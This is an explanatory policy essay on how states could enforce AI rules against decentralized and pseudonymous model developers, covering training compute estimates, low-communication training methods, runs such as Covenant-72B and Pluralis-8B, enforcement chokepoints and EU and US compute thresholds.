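# Enforcing AI rules against pseudonymous and decentralized model development

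## The problem, the basic terms and the points where a state can act

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence mostly write rules for companies, which have names, addresses and data centers. Some language models now come from developers who lack one or more of these. Groups of strangers train models together over ordinary internet connections, and people who use pseudonyms modify and republish models whose internal parameters are public. There is some precedent for judging how far a state could make such developers obey, because police and financial regulators have pursued anonymous online markets and cryptocurrency services for more than a decade. But building a large AI model requires far more specialized hardware than hiding a payment does.

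*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that anyone with enough hardware could help train without asking for approval. The participants appear in the paper only as identifiers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that uses cryptographic keys in place of names. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identifiers and treat that as a minimum number of participants because an identifier can change owners. Anyone can now download the finished model from the hosting site Hugging Face, where Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B* page gives a permissive license and the few lines of code that load the model.

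If a regulator decided that this model broke a rule, it would have to identify the contributors before it could write to them. It could also write to Covenant AI, the company affiliated with several of the paper's named authors, or to Hugging Face. Another option is Cloudflare, the American internet company on whose storage service the participants exchanged their results. The regulator could also ask who operated the validator, the program that scored each contribution and selected which ones entered the model. None of these parties can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded.

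### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training finds good values for the weights. Chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with what follows, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Running a model means using its weights to produce text without changing them. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weights model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or fine-tune it.

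The usual measure of the work is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the standard kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the training compute C:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for programmers, derives the factor of 6. For each token, the model's prediction takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes another 4. Running a model involves only the prediction, so it takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

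A model's training compute in FLOP is roughly six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. For a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, that gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the European Commission's figure in its guidelines for AI developers, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula. Fine-tuning it into a chatbot used 14.8 billion tokens, so it took a little over 1% as much compute. A thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training used as much compute as more than three billion such answers. An agency that looks for large concentrations of chips therefore has a fair chance of noticing training, but a poor chance of noticing fine-tuning or a model answering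 queries.

Some laws impose duties when a model's training compute passes a threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, for example, gives 10²³ FLOP as one indication that a model counts as general-purpose. A regulator can calculate training compute from a model's parameter count and the amount of training data only if it knows both. Otherwise it has to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time, and the share of that speed they achieved, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, gives 90% confidence ranges for such figures, from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative estimates. Estimates for a secretive developer's model are likely to be near the speculative end, so a regulator may not be able to tell which side of a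 threshold the model is on.

### One coordinator or none

Chips that train one model must keep their copies of the weights in sync. In a data center they do this at every step over very fast cables, which is the main reason developers have put the chips in one place. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for many steps and then exchange compressed summaries of how their weights changed. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500, which could let ordinary internet connections handle the traffic.

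Their paper is mainly meant to stop policy writers from confusing two uses of this technique. A large company may spread one training run over several distant data centers, usually because no single site can get enough electricity, and keep full control of the run. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, though "multi-site training" is harder to misread. They define decentralized training as training on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinating entity.

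The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears of regulators losing track of multi-site training are overstated. According to the article, only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity, even across all their sites, to train a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time).

Decentralized training is defined both by who owns the computers and by having nobody in charge, but existing projects mostly meet only the ownership condition. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, as their example, but Lidin and colleagues class it among the runs that admitted only approved participants. Kryś and colleagues also concede that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote. A network may still rely on a single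 server that merges everyone's updates, or on an organization that assigns the work and monitors the machines. It seems safer to use "decentralized training" to describe who owns the hardware, and to ask separately who runs the project.

### Blockchains, mixers, darknet markets and DAOs

Most of the relevant enforcement record comes from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers store and update together, under fixed rules about which new entries to accept, so that no single record-keeper can alter it. A user controls an account with a secret key. The public can see the account's address and transactions but not the user's name. Users are pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because anyone who links an address to a person can read that address's whole history. Many blockchains also hold smart contracts, which are programs that run when somebody calls them. Some are immutable,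 meaning even their authors cannot change or stop them. According to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, the group that trained Covenant-72B used a blockchain called Bittensor to keep time-stamped records of contributions and allocate rewards.

A mixer obscures the trail of cryptocurrency payments on a blockchain. It pools coins from many users and pays each of them an equivalent amount from the pool, so that an observer cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. Some mixers are businesses that hold their customers' coins during the process, while others are smart contracts. Thieves use mixers, and so do people who want to keep their finances private. According to Bitcoinist's *Treasury’s GENIUS Act Report Backs Mixers*, a March 2026 US Treasury report to Congress endorsed lawful uses of mixers and asked for a law that would let platforms freeze suspicious funds.

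A darknet market is an online shop, mostly for illegal goods, that visitors reach through anonymity software such as Tor. Tor passes traffic through a chain of relays, so the buyer and the site do not learn each other's internet address. Administrators run the market, typically hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and take a commission. They conceal their names, but police have repeatedly found their servers and the money they hold for others.

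A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs a project by votes of its token holders. A vote may release money from a common fund or change a smart contract, and in some DAOs software carries out the result automatically. Voting power usually depends on how many tokens a member holds, so a few large holders can control a DAO with thousands of members.

### Hidden people, scattered hardware, missing operators

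An AI project can have any one of three properties without the others: its participants are unknown, its machines are widely dispersed, or nobody can shut it down. The term "decentralized AI" tends to suggest all three.

| Case | Are the people hidden? | Is the hardware spread out? | Does anyone operate it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's multi-site training run | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pseudonymous person fine-tuning on one rented machine | Yes | No | Yes |
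| A darknet market | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| An immutable mixer with known authors, such as Tornado Cash | Authors no, users yes | Yes | Not its core program |
| Covenant-72B | Contributors yes, company no | Yes | In part |

Training can be spread across many people's machines and still depend on one operator. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, was trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The paper states that "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster", but it also describes a single gatekeeper program, the Authorizer, that admits each machine, checks its software and assigns it a part of the model. The researchers' company, Pluralis Research, hosts the services that save and monitor the run. A state that wanted to stop the run would start with the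 Authorizer and these services, and could ignore the people who contributed machines.

Insiders may disagree about who controls a network. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, said Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves held authority over the network despite its promises, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions, the newly issued tokens that reward each project on the network. Steeves denied having the power to do that, as The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. A court would have to settle such a dispute with evidence of who held which keys and permissions, and would give little weight to a project's description of itself.

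### Where a state can act

Enforcement works best at a chokepoint, a resource or service that few parties supply and that an activity cannot easily do without. AI development offers several places to look for one:

- Chips. A handful of firms design advanced AI chips, manufacture them and build the machines that print them, so a state can restrict sales or keep a register of owners.
- Rented computing. Developers who own no chips rent them from cloud companies, which have customer accounts and can see how heavily each customer uses the hardware.
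- People. A state can fine, sue or prosecute founders, engineers and contributors once it knows who they are and can reach them.
- Money. Contributors who earn tokens generally need an exchange to turn them into ordinary currency. The organizers also raise conventional funds: Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in six startups by 2025.
- Hosting. Somebody has to store the weights where others can find them, and the participants in a run may need shared storage while it lasts.
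- Users. Businesses that build products on a model are easier to find than the people who made it, and have more to lose.

Cloud companies, exchanges and hosts are intermediaries between developers and users. They are attractive targets for enforcement because their identities are known and they want to stay in business. Each point of control is useful only at certain stages. Control over chips and rented computing can prevent a training run, but it does little about a finished model small enough to run on a home computer. Hosts matter most before copies of a model have spread.

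### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether enforcement works are often using different standards. The strictest is to stop every instance. This is the right standard if a single copy in the wrong hands could do enormous harm, but it is almost impossible to meet for anything people can copy for free. A state may instead aim to keep an activity small, so that a determined minority carries on but the general public has no easy access. Or it may aim only to make the activity slower and more expensive, which is useful if somebody uses the delay to prepare defenses. Kryś and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest that governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and defensive technology keeps up.

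Whether enforcement counts as a success depends on whether the standard is ending an activity or raising its costs. When police close a darknet market and its sellers move to another, which researchers call displacement, the police have not ended the trade. But they may have raised its costs, if the sellers lost stock, customers and reputation in the move.

### Privacy tools and scarce hardware

States have had little success suppressing privacy software. PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, outlasted a three-year US criminal investigation of its author, and Tor is still running after two decades of attention from police and censors. Such tools are easy to copy, need no rare materials, and survive as long as a few volunteers keep maintaining them. Published model weights share these traits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, even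 Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who favor governing AI through its hardware, describe data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share and inherently difficult to control.

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through chips on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable, since it often takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Owners can physically keep others from using their chips. Computing power is easy to measure and report. And the supply chain runs through very few firms. No mixer ever depended on anything comparable, but Covenant-72B did, despite its openness. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, and 24 participants were active on average, so nearly 200 chips were typically in use. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest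 decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. It found that they were growing around 20-fold a year but concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different activities. Training a large model from scratch needs equipment that a state can count. Copying, running and fine-tuning a released model look much more like the privacy tools.

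The main disagreement is over whether training will continue to need scarce equipment. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralized training as a way to overcome the compute bottleneck by breaking the work into pieces that consumer machines can handle. Consumer graphics cards fall outside the controls that Sastry and colleagues propose, which cover data-center chips and deliberately exempt small-scale computing. Training on these cards has so far proved feasible, but on a smaller scale, since Pluralis-8B used roughly a twentieth of the compute that Covenant-72B did. A shift in training methods could make the cards more useful. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, requires less communication between chips than initial training, and developers have come to rely on it more.

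The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so a state could govern it only by controlling all distributed computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if decentralized methods keep scaling. Kryś and colleagues expect hardware controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future, because these methods change where the chips can be without reducing how many a developer needs.

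## What decentralized and pseudonymous developers can build

Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented model that strangers have trained together over the internet, performs about as well as a model that Meta released in 2023. This was possible mostly because developers found ways to send less data between machines. But companies now publish the weights of much stronger models, and a developer who wants to stay unnamed can fine-tune one of them with a tiny fraction of the work that training from scratch takes.

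### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to split training across machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to process. After each batch, the machines combine the weight changes they have computed so that all copies stay identical. Each machine's set of changes is as large as the model. The links inside a data center can carry that much data quickly, but a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second.

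Jaime Sevilla, who wrote the December 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. If each machine sends and receives 32 bits per parameter, one update takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

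All 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. Faster chips would not help, because nearly all of that time is spent waiting for data. Over the same connection, a group willing to wait ten minutes for data on each update could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

Machines that drop out and participants who cheat also cause problems. Sevilla thinks good engineering can handle both, and considers bandwidth the more serious obstacle.

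### How developers cut the traffic

The most important change was to synchronize less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues described DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each participant trains the current model on its own text for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates how its weights have changed. The participants average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and start the next round. Douillard and colleagues found only a small drop in performance with up to 500 local steps per round.

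The drop grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one to reach the same quality. That figure extrapolates far beyond eight participants, but it suggests that training becomes less efficient as more small contributors join.

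Participants can also shrink each update by rounding its numbers to fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). Both methods discard information, but each machine can recover some of it by keeping a record of what it left out and adding that to later updates, a technique called error feedback.

Covenant-72B combined all of these. Participants trained for 30 steps, then sent one value in every 64. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, so 14 bits replaced the 2,048 that 64 uncompressed values would need. This matches the 146-fold compression Lidin and colleagues report. Because participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of roughly 4,400. That saving would cut Sevilla's 5,000 years to a little over one. In the actual run, each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

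These methods still require every participant to have enough memory for the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B's contributors needed eight data-center chips each. Pluralis Research avoided this requirement by dividing the layers of Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages and having each machine hold only one. A program called a trainer sent each piece of text through one machine per stage to get a prediction, then went back through the same machines to work out how to adjust the model's weights. Most of the data sent over the internet was intermediate results between stages, which Pluralis compressed about 100-fold. Machines holding the same stage also averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps.

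This approach suits large models because, as layers get wider, computation grows with the square of their width while traffic between stages grows only linearly.

The Pluralis-8B training run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing capacity as a comparable cluster of H100s. How much quality the model lost is less clear. Avraham and colleagues found that a centralized reference run produced slightly smaller prediction errors, but the reference used the same compression and averaging and covered only 27,000 of the original run's 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore measures the harm done by unreliable machines but not any harm done by compression.

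A more radical approach trains each part of a model separately, against its own target, so that no machine has to wait for signals from the rest. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* reports an error of 1.36 for this method on a small text benchmark, against 1.32 for ordinary training. On a simulated slow network where only 42% of updates arrived in time, an earlier version's error rose from 2.10 to 2.60. The experiments were tiny compared with the other runs here, so it is unclear whether the method works for large models.

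Reinforcement learning suits training over the internet better than any of these, because most of the work consists of attempting problems, which machines can do independently. A worker downloads a recent copy of the weights, generates several attempts at a problem, and sends them back. Training machines then update the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and publish the new version. The workers don't wait for the newest version, so their attempts often come from weights two to five updates old.

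The main drawback is extra computing. The training machines have to run each attempt through the current weights again, and the system discards groups of attempts that scored alike because it can learn nothing from them. Learning can also become less stable when workers use old weights, which limits how far behind they can fall.

### The main runs

The table compares runs that trained, or set out to train, a model from scratch. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the usual formula for estimating training compute.

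| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, with about 17 contributing per round |
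| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at a time |
| Crowd-v1 (August 2026) | 0.66 billion | None yet | None yet | Open to volunteers |

INTELLECT-1 was decentralized in a fairly weak sense. Contributors needed Prime Intellect's approval, and Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* explains that at first they had to contribute through the company's own platform, by renting H100s that the company had selected. The model was respectable for its training compute. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which dates from the same period and used a similar amount.

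On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 33%, where guessing would give 25%. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, scored 24%. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research presents Consilience as a demonstration that the method works at scale and says it will now concentrate on performance.

INTELLECT-2 (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI*, counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe while the run was under way. Epoch AI puts the number of machines at over 800. These machines did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights. Prime Intellect then trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

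Covenant-72B was a large step up. It scored 67% on MMLU, slightly above the roughly 66% scored by two centrally trained models of similar size, Meta's Llama 2 70B (from 2023) and LLM360's K2. It did a little worse than both on tests of everyday reasoning. The chat version was better than K2's at competition mathematics (26% against 19%) but clearly worse at grade-school word problems (64% against 79%). Lidin and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to differences in data and training recipe. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the models differ in all of these respects at once. Llama 2 also had nearly twice as much training text. Still, decentralization doesn't seem to have ruined the model.

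Covenant-72B's contributors were pseudonymous, but a named company ran the project and fine-tuned the chat version itself, outside the network. Even the network's co-founder, who goes by "Const" on the blockchain, appears under his legal name, Jacob Steeves, in Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre*.

Pluralis-8B accepted much weaker hardware, but it was more centralized than its open admission of contributors suggests. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps entirely on its own machines. After that, it kept 44 of its own machines in the run, alongside about 60 outside machines at any one time. Only Pluralis's machines held the first and last stages of the model or computed the averages. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and they present full decentralization as a goal.

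The outside machines in that run may not have been home computers either. Most had consumer graphics cards, but the median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of about 700 megabits per second. Those are server specifications, so many contributors were probably renting machines or using professional equipment. Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at some point. It turned the others away mostly because the run was full.

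CrowdGPT is the only project here whose lead developer is pseudonymous. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, names the author only as "Vxtzq". In August 2026 the card still described the weights as random numbers for volunteers to download and train, so there was no working model to evaluate. Even training it on a trillion tokens would take only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of Covenant-72B's compute. The project also relies on ordinary central services, with its code on GitHub, its weights on Hugging Face and its own website.

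Every substantial run so far has had a named company behind it. The training methods don't require one, but somebody has to write the software, prepare the data, attract contributors and fix the run when it goes wrong. Investors and employees also usually want to know who they are dealing with. A pseudonymous group with enough money could presumably do this work too, and five runs are too few to rule that out.

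Some developers have since aimed higher. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes distributed training at the scale of a hundred billion parameters. Training a model of that size on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would take about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a modest increase. Bittensor's Subnet 3, since renamed Teutonic, is the part of the network that had hosted Covenant-72B. After Covenant AI left, the subnet planned to train a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). This was only a plan in April 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the network can do without the team that built its best model.

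A centralized project with open methods is operating on a much larger scale than any of them. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's compute. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the chips. Anyone can watch the run, but its leaders are named and they didn't need strangers' hardware.

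### How far the growth could go

Sevilla estimates that the largest decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold from 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If those rates held, decentralized training would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year and close a thousandfold gap in about five years. Sevilla's estimate is five and a half.

Long before that, the trend would reach sizes that matter to regulators, because lawmakers have used 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP as compute thresholds. Starting from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the time needed is:

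- for 10²⁵ FLOP, a 21-fold increase: log 21 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1 year, or about March 2027
- for 10²⁶ FLOP, a 208-fold increase: log 208 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1.8 years, or about December 2027

I would not put much weight on these dates.

Most of the 20-fold rate comes from the early years, when runs were so small that one new project could multiply the record. INTELLECT-1 came out in late 2024, and Covenant-72B followed about 15 months later with eight times the compute. That is growth of a little over fivefold a year, close to the frontier's rate. At that pace, decentralized runs would reach 10²⁵ FLOP around the start of 2028 and 10²⁶ in 2029. The 20-fold rate would have produced a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, but Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralized run with a known compute figure.

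Sevilla uses two older networks to estimate how much hardware such networks might attract. Folding@home, whose volunteers run protein simulations for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network that sustained that speed for 100 days could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, roughly what GPT-4 took. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. Its mining chips can't train language models, but the same money would buy a gigawatt data center capable of a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

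Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralized runs have room to grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current growth could last three to six years. That duration looks too generous, because at the current rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Either growth will slow or runs will reach their size limit well before the five years needed to catch up, which strengthens Sevilla's conclusion that decentralized training won't reach the frontier this decade.

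Money may be the tighter limit. Macrocosmos, a competitor, says taking part in Covenant-72B cost each participant about $50 an hour. The batch sizes and round lengths that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 80 days of training, so with an average of 24 active participants, the hardware would have cost a little over $2 million. At the same price per operation, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $50 million and 10²⁶ about $500 million, more than three times the venture capital that Kryś and colleagues counted in the whole field. Cheaper chips will lower these figures, though probably not 20-fold a year.

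Contributors who work for tokens also need the tokens to keep their value. Bittensor's token fell 15% when Covenant AI left, The Block reported. Covenant AI was the network's leading developer and left a month after the network's greatest success, so another 20-fold increase there does not seem likely.

Smaller training runs can still be harmful. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute each year, so decentralized models can keep improving even if their training runs don't grow. Sevilla concludes that regulators who enforce rules through large data centers can't reach models small enough for decentralized networks to train.

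### Starting from a published model

Most pseudonymous developers have no reason to organize a run like this. Fine-tuning an existing 72-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 11,000 times less than training Covenant-72B took. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in under four hours.

The models these developers can start from are much stronger than any produced by a decentralized run. Meta's Llama 3.1, which is no longer new, has a version with 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI places Llama 3 among the models that took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 40 times Covenant-72B's compute.

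The best open-weights models trail the best closed ones by some months. Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralized run, matched a model that was already almost three years old. A pseudonymous developer who wants a capable model will therefore nearly always do better by adapting a company's model than by joining a decentralized run. Even INTELLECT-2, a leading decentralized project, was built on a company's model.

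Fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, so it won't produce a model much more capable than the best open ones. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. The largest models need far more memory than any home computer has, since a trillion parameters fill a terabyte at one byte each. A developer can rent suitable machines, choose a smaller model, or share the computation with others. With BigScience's *Petals* software, a user who has one consumer graphics card can fine-tune models of up to 405 billion parameters while volunteers' machines hold most of the layers.

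### The case for decentralized development

Supporters of decentralized training mostly worry about who controls AI. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* argues that if only a few firms can afford to train large models, those firms will also decide what counts as an aligned model. The company wants to let people use the great deal of computing power that sits idle around the world. Lidin and colleagues likewise expect pooling hardware to let groups train models that none of them could afford alone.

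How much access this provides depends on the design. A place in the Covenant-72B run cost $50 an hour, or about $1,200 a day, and Macrocosmos objects that hardly anyone could take part in a run that was officially open to all. Machines with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, which many enthusiasts own, could join the Pluralis-8B run, although they also needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory. People who contribute nothing can also benefit when the developers publish the weights, as Covenant AI did.

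Avraham and colleagues hope to build networks from which nobody can extract a model's complete weights, because each participant holds only a slice. The model would be decentralized but not open. Its contributors would own it jointly and could earn money from it, which might pay for larger training runs than volunteer contributions can.

Low-communication training could also make it possible to train on data that its owners are not allowed to share. Hospitals, for instance, could each train on their own patients' records and send out only the changes to the model's weights, an approach known as federated learning. These changes can leak some information about the records, so the hospitals would need further protections. The large runs have mostly not realized this benefit yet, since Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both trained mainly on public web text.

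The argument about power is the most important of these and the hardest to assess. Spreading hardware does not by itself spread control, as Covenant AI's quarrel with Bittensor illustrates. Unchained reports that Sam Dare also alleges Steeves arranged large sales of the network's token to put Covenant AI under financial pressure. Marin shows that researchers can work in the open on centralized hardware, but it relied on a donor with close ties to the leading chipmaker to supply that hardware. Decentralized networks at least give developers an alternative if such donors lose interest, and a government that suppressed the networks would remove that alternative along with the risks.

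## Deciding which rules apply and who must obey them

Before an agency looks for chips or people, it has to find a rule that somebody may have broken. Decentralized projects and pseudonymous fine-tuners often fall outside the main AI laws, because lawmakers wrote them for large companies and usually tied them to amounts of training compute that small groups don't reach. Covenant-72B exceeds only the EU's compute threshold, the lowest in force in December 2026. The resulting duties are light, because anyone can download the model's weights for free.

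### The rules in late 2026

| Rule and status | Trigger | Main duties | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | About 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Provider | Same |
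| California's SB 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework from large developers | Frontier developer | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, plus disclosures filed with the state | Frontier developer | $1 million per violation, or more for repeats |
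| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10²⁵ FLOP for a pause; listed traits for a ban | Stop; later, obtain a federal charter | Any person or entity | 20 years in prison |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty (draft) | 10²² FLOP for approval; 10²⁴ for a ban | Approval and monitoring, or no training at all | States, which would bind their residents | Sanctions, then stronger measures |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the EU's lower compute threshold, which is only indicative. According to the law firm Freshfields, a speech-transcription model above the threshold can fall outside the rules, while a versatile model below it can fall within them. The Commission's draft had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, which would also have covered INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B.

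The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026. According to the trade outlet Forkast, it has been using its power to demand information from more than 30 AI companies. Such a demand needs a recipient, so it is of little use against a group the Commission can't identify.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will write the detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, though Hochul's announcement had mentioned $3 million for repeat violations.

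Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would use the same 10²⁶ threshold.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more until a new federal department had staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would then have to file plans before starting work and get approval before any public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). A separate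 ban would cover any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to modify its own functions. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, and it has not become law.

The strictest limits are in a proposed treaty that no government has adopted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, and the four with numerical limits would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

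Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily but would have trouble training a model large enough to fall under the ban.

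### Covenant-72B as an example

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is nearly five times the EU's lower threshold, about a twentieth of its upper threshold, and about 1/200 of California's and New York's. Even if the figure were off by a factor of three in either direction, the model would stay on the same side of each threshold. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would not apply either.

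Under the draft treaty, the run would have needed official approval and monitoring. Each contributor would also have exceeded the limit on unmonitored chips, because each needed at least eight B200s, which together equal about 18 H100s. Most machines in the Pluralis-8B run had consumer graphics cards and fell far below that limit. The treaty could apply to that run only on the basis of its total compute, or by treating the networked machines as a single cluster.

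In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model must normally do four things: keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a model must have a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that developers lose the exemption if they make money from the model, for instance by charging commercial users or collecting personal data in return for access.

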